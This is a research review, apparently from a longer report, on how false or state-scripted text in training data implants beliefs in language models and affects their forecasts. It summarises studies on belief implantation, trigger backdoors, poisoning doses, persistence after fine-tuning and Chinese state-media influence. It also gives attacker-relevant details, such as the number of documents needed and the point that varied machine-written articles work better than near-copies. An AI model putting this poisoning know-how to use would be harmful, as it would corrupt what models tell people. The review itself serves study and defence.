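A model might repeat a false claim without using it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models apply a false claim in other tasks, defend it when challenged and represent it internally as they do true statements. For each of 24 false claims, they trained the chat-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that another model had written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model.

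One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the higher temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven. It also took that temperature into account when answering questions about bakery safety and maintenance budgets that didn't mention the claim. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of an inverse square law, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

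Arguing with the models had little effect on most of the false claims. Slocum and colleagues told them, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against each claim for four turns. The trained models usually kept asserting the claim and sometimes argued back in its favor. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help either. A Qwen model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

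Training instilled false claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In *Layer of Truth*, however, Churina and colleagues found that familiar facts were among the easiest to overturn. The apparent conflict may arise because they mostly tested short answers to direct questions. A model can learn to give a false short answer while keeping enough related knowledge to reject the claim when it checks for mistakes.

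The probability the model assigned to a false answer before training was a good predictor of how well training would implant the falsehood. It accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. The model's own ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted this less well. An attacker with access to a similar model could therefore estimate in advance which falsehoods a model would learn.

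The most worrying results for forecasting concern recent events. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activity. It detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three out of five about events shortly before it. However, the claims about later events were easy to plant, because many of them denied something surprising that had really happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. Even before it was trained on these claims, the model tended to treat them as plausible.

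Slocum and colleagues also found that a false claim had a weaker effect when it was only in the prompt. Models used it in their work but often gave it up in a debate. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Models trained on 10,000 documents about the fact stated it as their own knowledge, leaving readers no source to check, and held on to it better when a user objected. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in the ordinary model's intermediate layers as it processed the claim, but not in those of a model trained on it.

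Training models on a single falsehood also made them worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from fictional ones.

The apparent credibility of the documents mattered surprisingly little. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models learned the claims about equally well. A propaganda site may therefore not need to look respectable to influence a model, though the question is still open because earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested that models learn to give more weight to reliable-looking sources. The variety of the documents mattered more than their apparent credibility. With the total number of documents fixed, a more diverse set did not change answers to direct questions much, but it made the model far more likely to apply the claim elsewhere. Twenty near-copies of one article may thus teach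 a model to repeat a story without much affecting its wider reasoning. Operators would probably have more success if they used a language model to write many different articles around the same claim.

### How much false text it takes

The 250-document figure for triggers comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents but not with 100, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

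A trigger needs so few documents because its phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text teaches the model what should follow it. In the dam example, this is like having 250 pages that say "neglect" and none that say "shelling". A false claim about a well-known subject competes with true text, and a larger corpus usually contains more of that text. Souly and colleagues leave open how much data other behaviours would need. Graf and colleagues still use the 250-document figure to work out how many pages an attacker would have to target. However, the comments they planted in their own training experiments had no trigger and promoted one company over another.

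Those experiments give a better idea of how much planted text it takes to influence a model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained small amounts of planted questions and answers. Each planted set favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so 52–55% of the time, close to chance.

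Graf and colleagues report the dose as a share of all training tokens. But the larger models trained on more text, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share stands for very different amounts. Converting the shares into tokens gives a clearer picture:

| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of training data | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
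| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The effect depended mostly on the amount of planted text and hardly at all on its share of the data. About 270,000 tokens (more than 5,000 comments at roughly 50 tokens each) moved the preference by around 10 points, whether the model had 65 million or 709 million parameters. In this respect a planted preference resembles a trigger, probably because the rest of the corpus doesn't settle whether Boeing or Airbus is better. But planted text is much less effective at changing a preference than at creating a trigger. Souly's 250 long documents, 420,000 tokens in total, were enough to make a model reliably produce gibberish. In Graf's experiments,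 a similar number of tokens made the model prefer the promoted company in about one more comparison in ten.

Slocum and colleagues also found that it typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, before models began to side with a false claim. Using more documents made models more likely to side with the more implausible claims. For plausible claims, training several times on a smaller set worked about as well, so 2,000 documents that a crawler collects repeatedly may have about the same effect as a larger number of different ones.

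In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. The 2,000 articles they used cost $5 to generate and increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%. The effect is small, but it appeared even though the corpus must have contained a great deal of accurate text about vaccines. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem, and the team built a separate check on the models' answers.

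An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), tested a heavier dose. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% promoted one side in each of 100 comparisons, or about a million tokens per comparison. Half of the comparisons concerned products and half concerned facts, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The models shifted towards the planted side, and the shift was still measurable after they had been turned into chatbots. Zhang and colleagues also report that an attack using a trigger to produce gibberish worked with only 0.001% of the data, but they did not test beliefs at doses below 0.1%.

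The amount of false text needed to change a model's answers depends on how well the truth is documented. When little in the corpus contradicts a false claim, a few hundred thousand tokens repeating it can have a measurable effect, and a few million can make a model assert it. When the truth is well documented, the balance between true and false text matters too. In *Layer of Truth*, the false version had to make up much more than half of the new text about a fact before it dominated the answers. Obscure subjects and very recent events are therefore the easiest targets, because a campaign can supply most of the training text about them.

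A single hoax produces far fewer documents than this. Even if all twenty Pravda pages about Zelensky's supposed phone call had reached a corpus, they would have been only 1% of the 2,000 documents at which Slocum's models began to change. The Pravda network has the best chance of changing what a model takes to be true with narratives it repeats in thousands of articles over several years. The roughly 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl cover many subjects.

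### Whether the effect survives later training

Most people use a model only after further training has turned it into a chatbot, and that stage can remove much of the effect. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean examples of instructions and good responses, a step called instruction tuning. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points of planted preference, the 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. The larger models lost more of the preference, although they had picked up at least as much of it. When the planted text had no labels marking questions and answers, and so looked more like ordinary prose, the largest model kept none of the effect. Each score rests on only 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a remaining difference of one or two points may be noise.

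Zhang and colleagues found more persistence after two rounds of clean training in models several times larger, but no clear relationship between a model's size and how well planted beliefs survived. They wrote all their planted text as conversations between a user and an assistant, the same format in which people use the finished model. News articles and propaganda don't have that format, so Graf's result for unlabelled text is the closer guide to their effects, although Graf's model, at 1.3 billion parameters, is far smaller than a current frontier model.

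Less reassuringly, Slocum and colleagues found that false claims took hold at least as deeply in larger models as in smaller ones. But they trained models that were already chatbots and did no clean training afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The timing of false text may therefore matter as much as the amount, because a falsehood introduced early in pretraining is followed by much more training that could weaken it than one introduced in a late update, shortly before the model goes into use.

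## From a false belief to a wrong briefing, decision or forecast

Forecasting questions rarely ask about a false claim directly. They ask about an event that the claim would make more or less likely, so the damage depends both on how strongly the model believes the claim and on how much the claim matters to the question. Let C be the claim, E the event, and b the model's credence in C, meaning the probability it gives to C being true. The forecast should then be

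P(E) = b · P(E | C) + (1 − b) · P(E | not C)

P(E | C) is the probability of the event if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if the claim is false. The forecast is the average of the two, weighted by credence in the claim.

Suppose a false report says that a country has moved missiles to its border, and models are asked to forecast whether the neighbouring country will close the border within three months. The probability of closure is 0.70 if the missiles are there and 0.20 if they aren't. A model that assigns the report a 0.05 probability of being true forecasts 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.225. A model that picked up the report in training and assigns it a 0.90 probability forecasts 0.65. If the border stays open, the false belief raises the Brier score from 0.05 to 0.42.

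If the border closes for some other reason, the misled model gets the better score, 0.12 against 0.60, so the expected score is more informative than the score on a single question. Because the report is false, the true probability of closure is 0.20. A believer's expected Brier score is worse than that of a forecaster who gives the report no credence by b²d², where b is the believer's credence in the report and d is the difference between the two conditional probabilities (0.50 here). With a credence of 0.90, the penalty is 0.20, which makes the forecast worse on average than answering 0.5. Halving either b or d cuts the penalty to a quarter, and the penalty is zero if the claim has no bearing on the event.

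A benchmark could easily miss this. If one question in fifty depended on the missile report, the average Brier score would rise by about 0.004, close to the margin by which the AIA Forecaster beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

### Whether models use their beliefs consistently

The formula is the law of total probability. It holds for any coherent set of probabilities, but a language model's probabilities need not be coherent. Applying the formula to a model assumes that the model has the same credence in C however the question is worded, and that this credence affects the forecast even when the prompt doesn't mention C. The example also assumes that the false documents don't change the conditional probabilities. They could, because propaganda often describes the consequences of events as well as the events themselves.

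*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the law on seven current models. Each model read a short set of records and gave the parts of the formula in separate conversations. One item concerned a textile plant that might close. Three sources had reported on the plant, and the model had to judge from past reports whether one of them, a newspaper, was careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The correct probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

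Direct forecasts differed from those implied by the model's own component answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The average gap was much larger for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, at 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 points for a probability near 50%. For Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a substantial part of the gap persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Taking the median of several runs, as many forecasting systems do, would not remove that part.

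There is also evidence that a single degree of belief describes the strongest models' answers about a case reasonably well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the remaining answers in the right order 80–95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

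The information a model acts on can still differ from what it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that in medical diagnosis tasks, models' decisions contained information about the patient's condition that was missing from their stated probabilities, although the difference was small for the strongest models.

Forecasting systems handle each question separately, which makes consistency harder. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes incoherence between related forecasts as "the rule rather than the exception" for this reason. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence in 15 models that forecast stock returns, by calculating the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against each model's probabilities. One model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges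 of returns, but 0.82 to the two ranges combined. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, so a respectable Brier score is little evidence that a model uses its beliefs consistently. Adding a news headline to the prompt made the model they studied most closely less coherent.

All of these experiments put the relevant evidence in the prompt. A falsehood learned in training can affect an answer only if the model retrieves it from its weights, and the question often doesn't mention it.

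### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, traced false facts from training data to decisions. They trained eight open models further on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then used the models' answers to play a game called Guess the Capital. The main experiment added 1,000 false statements about each targeted country. The runs that the paper documents most fully targeted eleven countries and kept 465 true statements about each in the data.

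Each poisoned model had a matched control: the same model trained on the same text in the same order, except that the added statements named the true capital. The controls were needed because training can damage a model even when all the text is true, and that damage would otherwise look like an effect of misinformation. In a side experiment, a Llama model trained on true capitals answered every direct question correctly but repeated one irrelevant passage in response to all 768 decision questions.

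The game works as follows:

1. A board shows eight cities: the true capital, the false one from training and six others.
2. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. It doesn't see the board and has never trained on the game.
3. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the seven answers.

The groups of four are arranged so that any two cities are on opposite sides in exactly four of the seven questions. One wrong answer therefore can't change the pick. The false capital beats the true one only if it wins at least three of the four questions that separate them, or two and the tie-break. Because the rule is always the same, any change in the picks must come from the model's answers.

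Tian and Rizoiu also tested each model directly by checking which of the two capitals it rated as more likely to complete a sentence about the country. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Model | False answer on direct probes | False pick in game, control → poisoned | Correct pick in game, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
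| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models favoured the false capital on 96–100% of direct probes, but false picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Tian and Rizoiu also tested six models with four times as many false statements. False picks rose further in all six, but to no more than 19.6%.

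### Why the probes and the picks disagree

Part of the gap arises because the probe records only which capital the model prefers, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. In a separate set of runs with the same number of false statements, the average preference for the false capital was 0.61 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.57 in the next smallest, where 0.5 means no preference. These scores are averaged per token, so they aren't true credences, but they suggest that the models were closer to undecided than convinced. In the missile example, a credence of 0.60 would give a forecast of 0.50, whereas certainty would give 0.70.

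The wording of the question matters more. The smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital on every direct probe and on 94.5% of questions that offered eight capitals. Other questions asked whether the capital was in a group of four cities that included either the true capital or the false one, but not both. On these, the model favoured the answer consistent with the false capital only 42.4% of the time, against 27–29% for the controls. Most of the drop therefore happened before the model had to apply the decision rule. The training statements were very similar to the direct probes, so the models had in effect practised those answers.

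Real misinformation might carry over better, because it is probably more varied than the five sentence templates Tian and Rizoiu used. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained applied a false claim more widely when the training documents were varied.

A fact can also pass the probe and still lead to worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the next model. Two control models trained on the same true text differed in this way in only about 3 and 1.5 games. In the smallest model, the true capital's lead in the cases that passed fell from 18.4 natural-log units per token before the false training (about 100 million to one) to 0.15 afterwards (about 1.2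 to one).

Many of the extra errors were answers other than the planted falsehood. Gemma's share of correct picks fell by 26.4 points, but its share of picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3. When the model bases some answers on the true capital and others on the false one, a third city may fit its answers best. Similarly, a forecast that combines several sub-questions could match neither the true nor the false account of events if the model answers some sub-questions from each. An auditor who looks only for the planted claim would then miss its connection to the forecast. Gemma's losses may also include some general damage, because in another run its answers got worse even on questions where the true and false capitals were in the same group.

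Asking a model to reason in steps can lead it to use a false belief. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models for the currency of a country's capital. For France, one model answered with the euro when asked only for the currency, but wrote "London" and then "Pound Sterling" when asked to name the capital first. Over 231 such questions, poisoned models of the same size gave the false city's details 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they didn't. The rate is uncertain because only four of the questions, all in one model, met the strict conditions for a clean comparison. Forecasting systems also split questions into parts and write out their reasoning, so a false premise has many chances to appear in the text the model works from.

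Questions that take a claim for granted have a similar effect. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) reports that general-purpose chat models supported false medical claims in 10% of answers when asked about the evidence directly and in 31% when the question presupposed the claim. An analyst's request for a forecast can easily presuppose a false claim too.

These results come from small models heavily exposed to false statements. At the main dose, documents containing false statements made up about 35% of the training text for the two smallest Qwen models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on narrow material often contradict themselves when someone repeats a question, while frontier models rarely do, and it warns against generalising from these fine-tuned models to frontier models. A frontier model might use a false belief more consistently than the small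 models did, which would make the belief easier to detect with a direct question but also let it affect more forecasts.

### A false story about the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually reported taking legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

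The researchers trained three versions of a model, one on the posts, one on corrected posts and one on neutral text, and repeated this with three random seeds. (The model is Qwen3.5 in the main text but the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B in the appendix.) The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training text, a far smaller share than in the capital experiment. Each model then answered 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

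The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 claims. Seven of nine briefings contained the claim, the highest share of any type of answer. The results varied widely between seeds, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12.

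Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. One news brief, for example, included the words "13 people were arrested for arson". Someone checking the answers for the number 183 would have missed more than half of them.

Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately to find out which taught a model the story. Passages about arson arrests led to arrest claims in 7 of 12 answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described the people as charged never led to an arrest claim, though 5 of 12 answers repeated the number. An article whose figures are all accurate can therefore still teach a model a false account of what happened, and in a briefing the account may matter more than the figure.

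The number also mattered for decisions based on a threshold. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then compared each answer with thresholds of 50 and 100, as an official might when deciding whether to open an inquiry. The correct answer, 24, is below both. As training continued, answers of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong threshold decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The models had mostly switched to 133, which is also above both thresholds.

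The false posts account for only some of the 86 wrong decisions. Models trained on neutral text got 68 of 96 wrong, so the false posts added 18 to an already high number. Models trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong. No model gave the correct count at the end of training. All three versions had also seen accurate passages saying that 183 people faced some form of legal action, which may have encouraged large answers. Each reply counts twice, so the real sample is smaller than 96.

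When the prompt explained the police categories, arrest claims disappeared from all 12 answers by the models trained on false posts, though three answers still had the wrong number of charges. A forecasting system might therefore avoid the false story if an accurate report exists and its search finds it.

### Correcting the fact without repairing the decision

A developer who discovers a false belief could train the model on the truth and then ask it the question again. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the result depended on how they had introduced the falsehood.

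In one design, the false statements replaced the true ones. Further training on true statements raised the models' preference for the true capital to 96–100%, so they passed the direct test. But they picked the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Control models trained on true statements from the start, then given the same further training, picked the right city in 88.4% of games.

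The corrected models seem to have mostly lost the ability to answer this type of question, although the result looks like a false belief surviving beneath a correct answer. Before the correction, the poisoned models had picked the right city in 81–94% of games. Afterwards, only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital. The models answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. They also got only 39% of questions right when both capitals were in the same group, where believing in either one would lead to the same answer. The controls could still answer these questions, so the combination of false training and correction appears to be responsible.

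In the other design, Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements and left the true ones in. Correction then restored the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and the decisions largely held up, with 82.7% of picks correct compared with 88.8% before the correction. Across three runs, the corrected models sometimes did better than their controls and sometimes worse. Some effect of the false training remained. The corrected models favored the true capital over the false one by a much smaller margin than the controls did, and when a prompt told them to use the false capital, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the controls.

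The second design is more like a real web corpus, where accurate pages usually remain alongside the false ones, so it is the better guide to real contamination. However, the two studies also differed in other ways, and neither covers more than three training runs. Tests on Llama are inconclusive because correction also damaged the controls.

The falsehood didn't fade when Tian and Rizoiu continued training on geography statements that left out the targeted countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Standard benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem. In an experiment on Qwen3.5 9B, scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 77.4% to 73.3% after truthful training and to 73.0% after false training, so almost all of the decline came from the extra training rather than the falsehood. A developer who corrects a model needs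 to test both the fact and the tasks that depend on it.

### The missing test on real forecasts

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have added false documents to a model's training data and then scored its forecasts against real outcomes. The view that contaminated training data makes forecasts worse is an inference from two separate findings, that false text changes what models treat as true and that those beliefs sometimes affect later answers and decisions.

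The closest evidence on estimates comes from Slocum and colleagues, who found that implanted claims affected their models' rough numerical estimates of related quantities. Forecasting is similar because the model has to draw consequences from a premise that nobody has mentioned. But the test recorded only whether each answer leaned towards the claim or the truth, so it doesn't show how many percentage points a probability would move.

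Other studies cover different parts of the chain. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) planted invented financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, through the user feedback that developers use to train their models. The share of false answers rose from 34% to 80.7%, but the answers were about past market movements and included no forecasts. *TimeGuard* (2026) measures forecast errors after poisoned training, but in models that predict series of numbers. Its attacks rely on triggers, and the training data contains no news or factual claims. Two further studies, one by Lu and Zhang and one by Zhang and Stadie, scored forecasts of real events after planting false articles, but the models read the articles when they were asked the question, not during training.

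The formula gives a rough range for how far a forecast might move. If the forecast reflected the false missile report as fully as in the invented example, it would move by about 43 percentage points. If the model's credence in the report rose only as much as false picks did in Guess the Capital, by 1.7 to 14.4 points, the forecast would move by 1 to 7 points. The game may understate the effect, because its rule corrects isolated false answers and because written reasoning can lead a model to use a false premise. Retrieved articles could reduce the effect by contradicting the premise, or increase it by repeating the same story.

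Researchers could measure the effect directly by training matched models on true and false accounts of the same recent events, then scoring their forecasts on questions that resolve later. They could also ask each model separately how likely the planted false claim is to be true, how likely the forecast outcome is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false. The answers would show whether a bad forecast came from the false belief or from the way the model used it. The questions would have to depend on the planted claims, because even a large error on a few questions would barely change an average taken over many unrelated ones.

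## State-controlled media and answers to geopolitical questions

Researchers planted the falsehoods in the experiments so far. Governments publish far more text than any researcher could, and much of it is slanted without being false. A state news agency can report on a party congress without an untrue sentence while leaving out the arrests that preceded it. A model trained on such reports might describe the government more warmly, which is a slant in tone. Giving the wrong death toll for an air strike would be an error of fact. Slant and factual error need separate tests, because an analyst may notice a flattering adjective and discount it but could put a wrong number straight into a forecast.

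### From state scripts to a model's answers

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that government control of the press already affects commercial chatbots' answers through the text the models learn from. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data, so the team based its case on six studies, five of them about China.

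The first study looked for state-written text in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and members of the team had earlier identified 530,694 articles that appeared to follow such scripts. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and compared all of these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. They counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no shared sequences and 1 means identical ones. Two reviewers checked a sample of the weakest matches. One judged 85.6% of the matched pairs to be copies of each other or of a common source, and the other judged 94.8% to be.

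About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% for the economy to 24% for the most heavily scripted subjects. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest came from across the Chinese web, and the ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site and a site for reading fiction. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, who counted web addresses, found that state media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in their corpus. The matching documents from known government or news websites also made up about 0.2% of the Chinese text. The agreement is partly luck, because the two teams used different corpora and lists of outlets, but counting addresses clearly misses most of the copied text.

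A match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most matching documents share only some passages with a state article, and many combine unrelated items. Officials also impose standard wording on political subjects, so a page can match because it repeats that wording. The paper reports 41 times as many documents with state-coordinated text as documents from Wikipedia, but it identified Wikipedia documents by web address and state text by wording. When the team also matched Wikipedia by wording, the ratio fell to 12.

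The second study tested whether commercial models had learned this text. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending, counting near copies as matches. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were therefore almost certainly in the models' training data. But, as with the RT article that Llama could reproduce, this doesn't show where the text came from or whether it changed the opinions the models express.

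To test for an effect, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets about similar topics, and on random Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned each copy on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

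After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy, while the copy trained on random web pages still described it as an autocracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose scripts share characters with simplified Chinese.

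The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. An answer that drops one critical adjective counts the same as one that changes from calling a country an autocracy to calling it a democracy. The scripted articles were also the last text the model was trained on before fine-tuning, which adds to their influence. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that it does so more than other state-controlled reporting on similar events, but it can't be used to estimate how large the shift is in ChatGPT.

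### The difference between two languages

A model's answers depend most on the training text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media influence commercial models, the same question should produce an answer more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. They chose the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers, the rates for four commercial models ranged from 68.8% to 88.2% and were higher for the larger Claude and GPT models.

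The fifth study replaced the team's questions with 822 that users had put to ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All were about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model still gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

Answers might also differ by language for other reasons. Developers may have trained their models to respond differently to users in different languages. People writing in Chinese may also think better of their government than people writing about it in English, regardless of what newspapers print. Censorship complicates this second explanation, because a state that deletes criticism changes what ordinary people appear to think. A model could learn the resulting slant even if its training data contained no scripted articles.

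In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, which gives one government unusual influence over text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their leaders and their institutions, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, according to the World Press Freedom Index, the more the answers in its language favoured the government compared with the answers in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little between the two languages, or were slightly more critical in the national language.

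Press freedom is correlated with wealth, the amount of text online and many other factors, so the correlation alone can't establish the cause. The pattern appeared for questions about the country itself but not for questions about the United States or China, so it isn't a general tendency to be positive in certain languages. A lack of training text is also unlikely to explain all of it, since some countries with free presses, such as Iceland and Estonia, also have small languages.

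*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, correctly notes that none of its studies could prove the claim by itself. The studies support each other: the text is in the corpus, the models can recite it, training on it has the predicted effect, and the predicted difference between languages exists. They do not measure how much of the difference in a commercial model comes from state-coordinated text. Only a developer could find out, by training a large model with and without that text. The paper also offers no evidence that governments intended to influence language models when they wrote the articles.

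### The same tests on newer models

The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so Messing, one of its authors, built a companion website that repeats the main tests on models from 2026.

The difference between countries has persisted. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, the original 37 plus China. In a straight-line fit, press freedom would account for about 79% of the variation between countries. The original study kept questions that a model refused to answer in either language, but the website's *Cross-National Audit* leaves them out. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third, so its results cover a set of questions that is not a random sample.

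Every newer model also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had the smallest gap, with a score of 0.59 where 0.5 means no difference. According to the notes to the *Model Audit*, this is because its English answers already follow the official line and describe China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". In a direct comparison of nine models, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. The language gap is therefore a poor measure of a model's overall slant, because a model with the same slant in every language would score 0.5 and appear neutral.

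Messing also found that newer models complete state-coordinated phrases at much higher rates than older ones. Larger models memorise more, but some of the increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The scoring now searches the whole reply for the stretch that best fits the expected ending, so a longer reply has more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within one model is more reliable, because both are tested the same way. In that comparison, the completion rates for state phrases are still as high as those for ordinary phrases, or higher.

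### Judgements about a war

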